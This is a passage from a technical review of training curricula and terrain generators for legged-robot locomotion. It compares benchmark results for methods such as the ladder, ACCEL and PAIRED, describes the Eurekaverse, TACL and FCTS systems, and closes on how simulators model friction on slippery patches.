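Three of the four test sets contain random terrain, at a quarter, half and full difficulty. The fourth is held-out terrain with one kind of obstacle at a time: stairs up or down, slopes up or down, trenches, waves or blocks, each at four strengths. Most of these obstacles also occur in the training terrain, but the generator mixes them there. The held-out set also exceeds the training range, with upward steps of up to 8 centimetres, compared with 5 in training.

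The table gives success rates for ten of the curricula. The first number in each cell is for random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and the second is for held-out terrain.

| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Easy terrain only | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
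| Mixed difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Ladder | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| PLR with learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
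| ACCEL with learning progress | 89.9 / 55.3 | 64.0 / 40.4 | 28.0 / 23.0 | 59.0 / 30.1 | 14.8 / 9.0 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |
| PAIRED with edited terrain | 89.2 / 58.4 | 33.3 / 40.7 | 26.3 / 29.6 | 25.4 / 32.2 | 17.1 / 21.0 |

For each of the 20 combinations of five robots and four test sets, Gilewicz and colleagues form a top group of the best method and every method that is not significantly worse. The ladder is in 13 of these groups, ACCEL in 11, PAIRED in one (Spot on quarter-difficulty terrain) and uniform randomisation in none.

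The ladder's lead over ACCEL is small. The two tie for the best average rank across the five robots on quarter-difficulty terrain, and ACCEL has a slightly better average rank on held-out terrain (3.0 against 3.4).

### How much the easy start explains

Two of the curricula, easy terrain only and mixed difficulty, are controls. They use no feedback from the robot and no score, so any advantage they have over uniform randomisation comes from easier terrain alone. ACCEL and the ladder also begin with easy terrain, so if either beats uniform randomisation, the cause could be its method of choosing terrain or the easy start.

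On Go1's random terrain, the easy start accounts for nearly all of the gain over uniform randomisation. Uniform randomisation scores 34.9%, training only on easy terrain scores 61.6%, and the ladder scores 62.3%. ACCEL scores 53.7%, so adding regret scores and edits to the easy start made the result worse. The pattern on Barkour is similar, with 20.9% for uniform randomisation, 59.5% for training only on easy terrain and 54.7% for ACCEL.

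Training only on easy terrain also beats uniform randomisation at full difficulty. This suggests that its advantage at a quarter of full difficulty doesn't arise just because that test is closer to the easy training terrain, at a tenth of full difficulty, than to the full range. On Go1, uniform randomisation crosses 3.9% of the full-difficulty terrain, although it trained on exactly that kind of terrain. The policy trained only on easy terrain crosses 13.2%, and the ladder's policy crosses 19.1%. A robot that starts on terrain it cannot cross probably falls most of the time and learns little about walking from those falls.

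The easy-terrain policy also handles obstacles much larger than those it trained on. Its training terrain had upward steps of at most half a centimetre, before scaling for body size. In a stairs-only test on Go1, it succeeded half the time with 3.5-centimetre steps. Uniform randomisation reached the same success rate at 3.0 centimetres and the ladder at 4.1. Over steps this low, a steady gait seems to matter more than practice on stairs.

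On held-out terrain, ACCEL beats training on easy terrain alone on all five robots, by 2 points on W01-TEK and by 6 to 10 on the others. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that searching for high-regret terrain adds something beyond starting on easy terrain. Robust PLR tests the regret score more cleanly, because it draws terrain from the same full range as uniform randomisation and differs only in which terrain it trains on. On quarter-difficulty terrain, it gained 11 points on Go1 and 13 on Barkour, but nothing significant on the other three robots.

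The ladder and the mixed-difficulty control are simple alternatives to regret-driven generators. On held-out terrain, mixed difficulty comes within 4 points of the ladder on every robot except Barkour, where it is 9 points behind. Mixed difficulty needs only a random number for each terrain, with no record of successes.

### Why PAIRED did badly

PAIRED combines a learned generator with a regret estimate from two walkers, and either could explain its weaker results. The variant that edits stored terrain keeps the regret estimate but drops the generator. It did better than PAIRED on W01-TEK, and on Go2 the success rate rose from 11.3% to 26.3% on random terrain and from 10.0% to 29.6% on held-out terrain. This suggests that the problem is the generator, which earlier work also found hard to train.

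The regret estimate seems to be part of the problem too. This variant and ACCEL both start from easy terrain and make the same edits, but ACCEL scores terrain by the positive value loss of a single walker. On Go1's random terrain, ACCEL reached 53.7% and the variant 33.3%, and on Barkour the gap was 29 points. On held-out terrain, the gaps were only 4 and 6 points.

Mediratta and colleagues proposed imitation as a remedy for PAIRED. It hardly helped when the protagonist imitated the antagonist, changing the success rate on quarter-difficulty terrain by at most 1.3 points on any robot. When the two imitated each other, the policies almost never succeeded on Go2 (0.2%), but on Spot this variant did best on every test set.

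### Where the ranking changes

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the best method on quarter-difficulty random terrain differs from the best on held-out terrain. On Go1, ACCEL with learning progress leads on random terrain with 64.0% but scores 5 points below the ladder on held-out terrain. On Go2, the ladder leads on random terrain and ACCEL leads on held-out terrain. The largest reversal is on Barkour. PLR with learnability scores 31.1% on random terrain, against the ladder's 60.1%, but leads on held-out terrain with 45.2%.

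Methods that score about the same on random terrain can differ a lot elsewhere. The easy-terrain and ladder methods are less than a point apart on Go1's random terrain but 7.2 points apart on held-out terrain, so they would look equally good if tested only on the training distribution. Mixed terrain at low difficulty mostly tests whether the robot walks steadily, while the held-out set includes obstacles large enough to need a specific response, such as lifting a foot higher.

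Spot's results differ from those of the other robots. All 14 methods score between 14.1% and 17.9% on quarter-difficulty terrain, and their order is either unrelated to their order on the other robots or partly reversed. Spot's policies learned to walk, since they succeed on about 61% of flat patches, close to the 62% cap, but none could reliably climb a slope steeper than about 5 degrees. With results this low, something other than the choice of curriculum probably limits the robot, and rankings among the methods mean little. The methods differ more on Spot's held-out terrain, where the variant of PAIRED in which the walkers imitate each other scores 23.2%, almost twice the ladder's 11.9%.

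### How far the benchmark's results reach

All the policies in the benchmark are blind, so a robot detects a trench only when its foot drops into it. For 42 of the 56 combinations of method and robot (excluding W01-TEK), the policies could not reliably cross trenches of any width. A regret-driven search may waste effort on such terrain, because some of the regret there is irreducible. The BipedalWalker policies and the policy of Li and colleagues sensed the ground ahead, so the regret methods might do better against the ladder on a perceptive quadruped, but the benchmark can't show whether they would.

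On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped, so a longer run could change the methods' ranking. Every method also used the same learning algorithm with the same settings, and a different algorithm might cope better with hard terrain early in training.

The benchmark's ladder is also only partly hand-made. Rudin and colleagues designed their terrain types by hand and sorted the patches by difficulty. Gilewicz and colleagues kept the promotion rule but applied it to random mixtures of the eight parameters. Their result supports a hand-made rule for moving between difficulty levels, but does not show how hand-designed stairs and slopes would compare with generated terrain. Two other methods differ from their originals. PLR with learnability keeps a running store of terrain, while the original Sampling for Learnability regularly rebuilds its set. ACCEL with learning progress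 uses the score from LP-ACRL but not its sampling rule, so its mixed results are weak evidence about LP-ACRL.

Several comparisons are weak because success rates were low, such as those at full difficulty on Go2, Barkour and Spot. In some Go2 training runs, the robot never learned to walk. After uniform randomisation, the average success rate on flat ground was 51%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across the five runs.

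The counts of top groups also need care because a method with erratic results can get into a group when the test can't show that it is worse. On W01-TEK's quarter-difficulty terrain, the variant in which PAIRED's walkers imitate each other is in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points. The easy-terrain method averages 90.2% with a deviation of 0.7, but it is left out because the best method scores 91.2%. The benchmark also makes 13 comparisons for each of 20 groups at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 13 of these 260 comparisons would still come out significant by chance.

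The ladder's 13 groups are therefore decent evidence that it is a safe default, but weak evidence that it beats ACCEL. Uniform randomisation and PAIRED both look clearly worse on most robots. Training takes less than an hour on one graphics card for every method outside the PAIRED family, so a team with a new robot can compare the ladder, ACCEL and mixed difficulty on held-out terrain.

### Could a poor teacher be a good tester?

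None of these results measures how well a generator finds failures in a finished controller, and a generator that is poor for training might still do this well. For example, the protagonist in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments learned little from simple racing tracks, but those tracks would suit testing well because the antagonist could drive them.

The same goes for one of the sampling rules from which the robot learned so little in the flat-ground experiment of Li and colleagues. It favoured the tasks with the lowest rewards, which is close to what a tester wants if the tasks are known to be possible. The robot-arm study by Zhao and colleagues offers some evidence on finished policies, though not for regret-driven generators. Plain CMA-ES nearly matched the quality-diversity search at finding failures in two of the three policies, but was less useful for training overall.

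A direct test would freeze a trained policy and give each generator the same number of simulated steps to find terrain where the policy fails. The score would be the number of distinct failures that recur in fresh runs, counting only terrain that some other policy has crossed. Gilewicz and colleagues already have most of what this test needs. They identify the terrains that at least one of the 70 policies trained for each robot crossed. Their success rates imply that these make up roughly 98% of the full-difficulty set on W01-TEK, 89% on Go1 and an eighth on Spot.

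These shares suggest that the test would be more informative on Spot than on Go1. On Go1, the ladder's policy succeeds in only 19% of full-difficulty runs although most of the terrain is passable, so random draws would find plenty of real failures and a search would add little. On Spot, a search that only maximised falls would return mostly terrain that no policy has crossed. PAIRED's regret estimate is high only where the antagonist succeeds, so on Spot it could have an advantage in testing that doesn't show up in its training results.

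## Can a controller's own failures guide the next terrain?

Regret, learnability and learning progress each give a terrain a single score. A generator can rank terrains by that score, but it doesn't show whether the robot clipped a step edge, slid off a ramp or stopped in front of a gap. ACCEL, for example, edits high-scoring terrain at random because it has no information about which part of the terrain caused the high score.

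Three systems, Eurekaverse, TACL and FCTS, use more detailed feedback. They supply training terrain or routes to quadruped policies that sense the ground ahead, and nobody seems to have used them to test a finished controller. The resulting policies also ran on physical robots, but the main comparisons were in simulation. These comparisons share a baseline, Extreme Parkour, a 2024 training method that moves a robot to harder versions of hand-designed obstacle courses as it succeeds.

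### Terrain written as code

Eurekaverse, the system Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, uses the language model GPT-4o to write terrain as Python functions. Each function takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 and returns a heightfield for a course 12 metres long and 4 metres wide, with eight goals for the robot to reach in order. Code can describe far more arrangements than a list of eight or 64 parameters, but the terrain is still restricted because the researchers told the model not to add random roughness and to make obstacles that are usually at least a metre wide.

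A check removes broken functions. The code has to run, the ground has to stay below 3 metres, and the height can't change by more than 0.8 metres (twice the robot's standing height) between goals. More than half of the functions passed. The check catches errors such as heights in the wrong units, but it doesn't show whether a robot could cross the course.

Training then goes through five rounds:

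1. The language model writes a separate set of courses for each of eight training runs.
2. Eight copies of the policy train on their own courses for 2,000 updates each.
3. The program tests all eight policies on every course generated so far and ranks them. In the next round, each run starts from the best policy with a probability of 75% and from the second best otherwise.
4. The language model receives the courses that the best policy trained on, with statistics about its training, and writes changed versions for the next round.

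The statistics include the reward terms, the length of the runs, the number of goals reached and how often the feet landed too close to an edge. If the robot reaches more than 80% of the goals, the instructions call for a harder course, and below 20% they call for an easier one. In between, they call for different obstacles of the same difficulty.

These averages give only a rough idea of where the robot fails. The average is four goals whether every robot stops after the fourth goal or half stop after the first and half after the seventh, but the courses need different changes in each case. The instructions also tell the model to consider changing or removing any obstacle the robot gets stuck on. That lets training continue, but a tester would want to keep the obstacle and study it.

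Liang and colleagues tested the policies on 20 simulated courses that the language model never saw, each at ten difficulties. Policies from Eurekaverse reached nearly two more of the eight goals than policies trained on the Extreme Parkour courses, and performed almost as well as policies trained directly on the test courses. A full run took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards and cost around $15 in language model fees.

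Another experiment removed the statistics and always asked for harder terrain. The policies improved at the usual rate in the early rounds, then got worse as the courses became too hard for them. So even coarse feedback helps keep the difficulty at the right level. It is less clear how much of the lead over fixed terrain comes from the courses themselves, because Eurekaverse trains eight policies per round and keeps the best, while the controls that used only the first or last set of generated courses each trained a single policy. Eurekaverse uses 80,000 updates in total, with 10,000 going into any one policy.

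The lead over hand-made courses also did not hold up in a later test. In 2026, Parameswaran and colleagues reran Eurekaverse with a much newer language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tested the policy on courses from a scanned debris site. The policy succeeded in 29.4% of trials on the easy courses, against 29.8% for Extreme Parkour. The rates were 28.4% and 23.9% on the medium courses, and 0.8% and 11.8% on the hard courses.

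### Learning which stretches fail

*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TACL, a system that leaves the ground unchanged and searches for routes across it. TACL doesn't need a terrain generator, so it can work on any height map.

A route is a list of waypoints, and the program labels each segment between two waypoints separately. The time limit for a segment is its length divided by the commanded speed, plus a small tolerance. The failure label y is 0 if the robot reaches the next waypoint in time, and 1 if time runs out, the robot falls or the run ends in some other failure. A robot that stands still in front of a high platform therefore fails too. The label doesn't record the type of failure.

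A neural network called the evaluator learns to predict the label from the shape of the ground. Its input is the heights along the current leg of the route, the heights along the previous leg and the angle between the two. The previous leg matters because a robot that has just jumped down from a block reaches the next obstacle differently from one that has walked up to it. Another network compresses this input into a short code, which the evaluator turns into a difficulty d between 0 and 1. A higher d means that the current policy is more likely to fail.

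The sampler then looks for routes of a suitable difficulty. It gives each candidate route R an energy, and lower is better:

E(R) = H(R) + Σᵢ |dᵢ − d*|

H(R) is a large penalty for routes that leave the map or put a waypoint somewhere invalid, dᵢ is the predicted difficulty of leg i of the route, and d* is the target difficulty. The program draws the target at random from a fixed range centred on moderate difficulty. With a target of 0.5, a valid route whose legs have predicted difficulties of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 has an energy of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6.

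The sampler improves a route by moving its waypoints slightly at random. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy. It accepts a change that raises the energy from E to E′ with probability exp(−(E′ − E)/c), where the constant c shrinks as the search goes on. Early in the search, when c might be 0.2, it would accept a change that raises the energy from 0.6 to 0.8 with a probability of 37%. Accepting some of these changes helps the search escape from routes that no small change can improve.

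The policy trains on the resulting routes, then the cycle repeats with fresh trials and an updated evaluator. The target range stays the same, but the routes get harder because a platform that scored 0.5 for an early policy scores much less for a better one. On a map with obstacles from 5 to 60 centimetres high, early routes stayed on flat ground and low platforms, and later ones moved towards the highest obstacles.

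The difficulty score overstates the failure rate when the policy fails less than half the time, because the program stores equal numbers of successes and failures for the evaluator to learn from. If the policy fails on 10% of all route legs, half of the stored examples are still failures, so an accurate evaluator would give a leg with an ordinary 10% risk a score of 0.5. This does no harm when choosing practice routes, but a tester would have to correct for it before reporting a risk.

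### What TACL gained

The two main gains in the paper's abstract are 56.3 percentage points over training without a curriculum and 18.5 percentage points over the hand-made curriculum on the hardest terrain.

The figure of 56.3 doesn't quite match the experiments behind it. On platforms of different heights, policies trained on random routes succeeded in 39.57% of trials and TACL's policies in 94.54%. The difference is 54.97 percentage points, though the paper gives 55.97. On 1,000 random routes over the same map, the rates were 35.2% and 94.6%, a difference of 59.4 points. TACL more than doubled the success rate in both experiments.

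The 18.5 points come from a map that contains the four obstacle families of Extreme Parkour. The hand-made curriculum trained on one predefined route per patch, while TACL chose its own routes. The table gives success rates at the highest difficulty, early in training and at the end:

| Obstacle family | Hand-made, 5,000 epochs | Hand-made, 50,000 epochs | TACL, 5,000 epochs | TACL, 50,000 epochs |
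|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 18% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 24% | 96% |
| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 4% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 29.5% | 84.25% |

At the end of training, TACL led the hand-made curriculum by 84.25% to 65.75%. But the hand-made curriculum had averaged 86.5% after a tenth of the training and then got worse. A team that saved its policy during training would have done slightly better with the hand-made courses, and much sooner. The final lead also depends heavily on gaps, where the hand-made curriculum fell to 30%. Over the other three families, the average lead is less than 3 points. TACL did worse than the hand-made curriculum on parkour, which requires a manoeuvre that the hand-made routes lead the robot into and that random changes to a route rarely produce.

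The stronger evidence for TACL comes from a test in which the robot approached platforms from many directions. At platform heights that occurred in training, policies trained with TACL succeeded in 98.42% of trials, compared with 58.68% for policies trained with the hand-made curriculum. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that policies trained with the hand-made curriculum overfit to its fixed routes. Hand-made courses with varied approach angles might close some of the gap, but the experiments did not include them.

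The method depends heavily on its evaluator, as another experiment shows. Removing the network that compresses the ground into a short code reduced the evaluator's accuracy from 92.5% to 67.3% and the final policy's success rate from 94.6% to 47.4%. Yet the sampler's average energy was lower with the worse evaluator (0.013 against 0.021), since the routes closely matched predicted difficulties that were often wrong. Such a predictor could also mislead a tester who used it to look for falls, so its accuracy needs a separate check on new runs.

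With that check, TACL's evaluator could help test a finished controller. Like the predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on a humanoid's falls, it learns from past failures where others are likely. Given a scan of a building, it could mark the stretches of floor where the robot is most likely to fail, so that a tester could try those first. Liu and colleagues used it only to choose training routes.

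### One cycle of FCTS

FCTS stands for failure-guided curriculum tree search. It combines terrain written by a language model with a detailed record of where and how the robot failed. The search starts from a policy that has already learned some parkour, and it builds a tree. Each node in the tree is a saved policy (a checkpoint), and each branch is a training run that turned one checkpoint into another. One cycle goes as follows:

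1. The program chooses a checkpoint to train further. Starting from the original policy, it moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of Q + c · √N / (1 + n) until it reaches the checkpoint to expand. Q is the value of the best policy found along that branch so far, N and n count the visits to the parent and the child, and c is a constant.
2. It runs the chosen checkpoint in 512 parallel trials on a fixed set of validation terrains and finds the most common stopping point.
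3. It records the failure there: the location and distance travelled, the cause of termination, the tilt and heading of the robot's body, a heightmap of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres, a height profile along the middle of the course, and images from the simulator.
4. A language model receives this record and a history of the terrain already used on the branch. It writes a targeted terrain that reproduces the failure, a generalised terrain that varies the shape of the ground but keeps the same difficulty for the legs, and a combined terrain.
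5. The checkpoint trains on a mixture of half new terrain and half older terrain from its branch. Older terrain stays in use only if training on it did not noticeably lower the policy's value.
6. The program estimates the new checkpoint's value by training onwards from it. It makes three separate attempts, each with two more rounds of diagnosis, terrain writing and training. The value is the average progress of the three final policies on the validation terrains.
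7. Every branch on the path back to the original policy takes the new value if it is higher than its own.

The selection rule in step 1 balances promising branches against rarely visited ones. Suppose a parent has five visits and c is 0.2. A child with a value of 0.60 and four visits scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69, and a child with a value of 0.50 and one visit scores 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72. The program picks the second child, despite its lower value, because it has fewer visits.

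Step 6 exists because a terrain can be worth training on even if the policy scores no better right afterwards. But the step takes a lot of computation, because each new checkpoint requires one training run to create it and six more to estimate its value. Parameswaran and colleagues ran the cycles in parallel and completed 25 in 24 hours, or about 175 training runs.

The most common stopping point locates a failure more clearly than the average distance. If 300 of the 512 robots stop at a gap 4 metres into a 12-metre course and the rest finish, the average distance is 7.3 metres, where no robot stopped, while the most common stopping point is the gap. The language model can then receive the gap's width and the shape of the ground on both sides.

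The program also uses the most common progress to calculate a checkpoint's value, which hides less common failures. If 300 robots finish and 212 fall at the 9-metre mark, the most common result is a complete run, so the course counts as fully crossed although 41% of the robots fell. As a policy improves, the score misses more and more of its remaining weaknesses.

### Results on scanned sites

Parameswaran and colleagues compared the methods on simulated copies of two real sites, a debris site and a site with exposed beams. A program laid out some of the debris routes and graded them by how much the ground height varied within a robot-sized area. Other routes were specified directly. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the last waypoint within 100 seconds. Each method had 512 trials per route, and each graded row combines two routes.

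The baselines are Extreme Parkour, Eurekaverse, and a modified Eurekaverse whose language model also received the descriptions that FCTS uses for its validation terrains.

| Route | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Modified Eurekaverse | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, graded: easy | 29.8% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, graded: medium | 23.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, graded: hard | 11.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 44.7% |
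| Debris, graded: very hard | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Debris, specified directly: easy | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 36.7% |
| Debris, specified directly: medium | 5.1% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 23.8% |
| Debris, specified directly: hard | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 41.4% |
| Exposed beams: medium | 0.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| Exposed beams: hard | 10.9% | 19.1% | 23.8% | 27.7% |

On the debris site, FCTS had the highest success rate on every set of routes. It succeeded in 85.8% of trials on the medium routes, compared with 28.4% for the strongest baseline, and in 44.7% on the hard routes, compared with 14.9%. On the very hard routes, it failed in almost 90% of trials, while every baseline succeeded in less than 1%.

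A long course exaggerates differences between policies, because one failure anywhere ends the run. A robot with a 97% chance of passing each of five difficult spots finishes the route 86% of the time. If the chance is 78%, it finishes 29% of the time. So the gap on the medium routes could come from a moderate improvement at each obstacle. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest instead that a few critical places on each course account for most of the gap. They found three such places where the baselines fell and FCTS kept going, including a slope covered with rounded boulders.

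FCTS mostly loses its advantage on the exposed beams. On the medium route, Eurekaverse succeeded in 25.0% of trials and FCTS in 10.2%, a gap far too large to be chance variation between trials. On the hard route, FCTS roughly tied with the modified Eurekaverse, succeeding in 27.7% of trials compared with 23.8%, a difference within about one and a half standard errors. FCTS also made less progress there, with a typical robot reaching 28.6% of the waypoints compared with 42.9%. The beam site has large gaps and narrow supports, but the validation terrains also included gap jumps and narrow supports, so a lack of relevant examples doesn't obviously explain the loss on the medium route.

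### How much credit the failure record deserves

FCTS keeps all of its checkpoints. For each target site, the program tests them on the scanned terrain and selects the one that does best there to run on the site. The two sites therefore influenced the choice of policy, though not the generated terrain or the training. With 25 new checkpoints to choose from, this selection could matter a lot. If their success rates on a site had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of them would typically be about 20 points above their average.

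This procedure is sensible for a team that can scan a site before sending in a robot, and the results fairly represent the performance that team would get. They are weaker evidence about unscanned sites. The paper does not describe a similar selection for the baselines, so part of the difference may come from having more policies to choose from. This is unlikely to explain all of the 57-point difference on the medium routes, but the experiments do not show how much it contributes.

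The experiments also don't separate the effect of the failure record from that of the tree search. FCTS differs from the baselines in its failure record, its search over many checkpoints, its practice on older terrain, the trial training runs used to value each checkpoint and the selection at the end. The modified Eurekaverse controls only for the validation descriptions, which raised its success rate on the hard debris routes from 0.8% to 14.9% and made little difference on the others.

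Two further runs would settle most of this. One would keep the tree search but give the language model only average scores. The other would keep the failure record and train a single policy from one round to the next, without a tree. If the first did nearly as well as FCTS, the search would explain most of FCTS's gains.

The paper instead describes the tree's most successful branch. Its terrain began as uneven rubble, moved through sloping pillars and raised blocks with gaps between them, and ended as a mixture of everything. Parameswaran and colleagues connect the sloping pillars with the robot's success on the boulder slope. That is plausible, but they chose the example after seeing which robots succeeded, and they did not train a policy without the pillars to see whether it fell.

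The results also come from one search. The two "seeds" for each route are two batches of 256 trials with the same policy, so they don't show how a second 24-hour search would turn out. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, repeating the same training could shift the success rate by 20 points or more on some robots.

Nobody has compared FCTS with TACL, but they look complementary. Parameswaran and colleagues found that training directly on a scanned site does not reliably produce a policy that can cross it. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when training with random routes on their obstacle map, where the success rate stayed at zero, but their sampler turned that map into a workable curriculum.

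### The failure record as a test report

Of the three systems, FCTS comes closest to producing what an engineer would want from a test: where and why the robot failed, its posture, and the shape of the ground. FCTS uses this information only as input for the next terrain. The second and third steps of FCTS need no training, so they would work equally well on a finished controller.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in simulation testing: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which matters for acceptance and certification. The FCTS record clearly does the first. It also gives the most common failure on a particular course, but that is not the most likely failure in use, since nobody knows how often a robot will meet such a course.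 For the same reason, a fall rate over 512 trials applies only to that course. A language model chose the courses to cover the standard parkour skills, not to match the ground where a robot will work.

Recording only the typical failure is a bigger limitation in testing than in training. FCTS is designed to settle on one failure, an approach that *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises because it leaves the others unexplored. In training, once the policy has overcome one weakness, the next cycle can address another. A finished controller doesn't change, so every cycle would find the same failure.

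The 512 trials already contain the missing information, so the program could group the failures by location and cause and report the number in each group. A summary such as "tripped at the second hurdle in 180 of 512 trials, slid off the ramp in 60" would be more useful than a detailed account of the hurdle alone.

The test forms in *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, have spaces for other missing details: the robot's make, model and configuration, the scale of the apparatus, the lighting, and every successful or failed repetition. To claim 80% reliability with 80% confidence, the standard requires at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of completing ten runs in a row, so ten clean runs exceed the required confidence. In simulation, FCTS would meet this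 standard on the easy and medium graded routes, if the two routes in each grade are pooled, but on none of the others.

The published list of recorded items does not include the friction coefficient, the robot's speed or its joint angles. An engineer could tell from the recorded items that the robot fell at a step edge with its body tilted to the left, but not whether it arrived too fast or its foot slipped. Storing the starting state and random settings of a typical failed trial would take almost no extra resources and would let the engineer replay it.

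Even a complete record would not certify that a robot is safe. In July 2026 the international standards body ISO approved *Locomotion for legged robots* (ISO, 2026), a standard for testing how legged robots walk. It covers performance and explicitly excludes verifying or validating safety requirements.

Most terrain searches leave open whether the course is passable at all and whether the recorded cause of the fall is correct, but FCTS has the means to check both. Its tree already contains many other policies for the same robot, which a tester could run on the course. To check the cause, the program could run the unchanged policy on the targeted terrain before any training, since the language model writes that terrain to reproduce the failure. If the policy falls in the same way, the diagnosis is probably right. If it walks across, something else caused the fall, such as the way the robot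 approached the obstacle. The published cycle skips this check and goes straight to training.

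## What if the hazard is slippery ground and not its shape?

The searches described so far look for difficult terrain shapes or difficult routes across the terrain. A robot can also fall on a flat floor if its feet slip.

### When a foot slides

A foot presses down on the floor with a force f_z and pushes along it with forces f_x and f_y. It holds its place as long as

√(f_x² + f_y²) ≤ μ · f_z

where μ is the friction coefficient. On a slope of angle φ, gravity pulls a standing robot downhill with a force proportional to sin φ and presses it into the slope with a force proportional to cos φ. The robot therefore needs a coefficient of at least tan φ, which is 0.27 at 15 degrees. If μ is 0.12, it starts to slide at about 7 degrees.

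Braking adds to the sideways force. A robot that stops from 1 metre per second in half a second needs a friction coefficient of 0.20 on the flat and 0.48 on the way down a 15-degree slope. These figures are averages over all the feet, and a single foot can need more. If the force runs along the leg, a foot 15 centimetres ahead of a hip 50 centimetres high needs 0.3, so shorter steps are safer on a slippery floor.

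A model predictive controller repeatedly plans the foot forces for the next fraction of a second, and it needs a value for μ to keep those forces within the friction limit. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common simplification that limits f_x and f_y separately to μ · f_z. If the robot pushes equally hard forwards and sideways, the combined force can reach 1.41 times what the floor can hold, so a foot can slip even if the controller has the exact value of μ. A learned policy usually has no explicit limit, and how cautiously it moves depends on the floors it trained on.

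### Why a patch is different

Suppose a quadruped weighing 150 newtons, about as much as a Unitree Go2, needs 45 newtons of braking force. Its left feet are on rubber with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and its right feet are on oil with a coefficient of 0.1. Each side carries half the weight, so the rubber can supply up to 60 newtons and the oil 7.5. Together they could supply the 45 newtons, but a controller that splits the force evenly commands 22.5 from each side. The right feet slide and supply only 7.5. The robot brakes a third less than planned, and the uneven forces turn it to the left.

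The patch is dangerous because the grip changes before the controller can adjust. A floor covered in oil would offer even less grip, only 15 newtons in total, but a controller that keeps a history of its joint readings can adjust over the first few steps and walk more carefully. At the edge of a patch, the first foot lands with a force suited to rubber. When the robot leaves the patch, a foot that was sliding suddenly grips.

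A heightmap doesn't show a slippery film of oil or water, because the film has almost no height. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's elevation map with a photograph of the same floor. A box was clear on the map, a fallen bottle was hard to tell from noise, and a phone and a water spill did not show up. A perceptive controller that receives only terrain heights therefore can't see a spill any better than a blind controller can.

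### How simulators assign friction

The usual practice is to draw one friction coefficient at random and keep it for the whole run. Rudin and colleagues drew one for each simulated robot. Other projects draw one for each terrain, as in *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (Rytz, Ly and Havoutis, 2026), which uses values from 0.10 to 1.50. Its training starts with a narrow range and widens it as the robots follow their commands better. In both cases the grip is the same wherever the robot steps, so a policy can learn to infer it early in a run and then rely on it.

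A generator that places slippery patches has to set friction by region, but the coefficient it sets may not be the one that applies at the foot, because the simulator combines the coefficients of the foot and the floor. MuJoCo uses the larger of the two by default, so a foot with a coefficient of 0.8 on a patch set to 0.1 still gets 0.8 and slips no sooner. A simulator that averages them would use 0.45. To make the patch slippery in MuJoCo, the generator has to give the patch priority over the foot or lower the foot's own coefficient.

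Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QuadVerse*, set friction by region to match real ground. They reconstruct an outdoor scene from video, divide it into regions such as grass, tile and ice, and estimate a coefficient for each region:

1. A language model guesses a coefficient from the name of the surface.
2. If the guess is above 0.5, the program keeps it, because the robot's path hardly depended on the exact value in that range.
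3. Otherwise, the program replays the commands from a real Go2 walk in simulation, trying values up to 0.2 above and below the guess in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one that brings the simulated path closest to the real path.

On ground with mixed friction, the simulated robot's position was off by an average of 0.70 metres with one friction coefficient everywhere, 0.20 metres with the language model's guesses and 0.12 metres after fitting. Most of the improvement came from knowing which regions were slippery. The 0.12 figure may understate the error if the replays used to measure it include those used for fitting.

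The method gives each region a single friction coefficient, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may work less well where grip varies over short distances. It would also miss a spill that appeared after the video was recorded. But it produces the kind of friction map a patch generator would need as a starting point.

### Crossing from grip to oil

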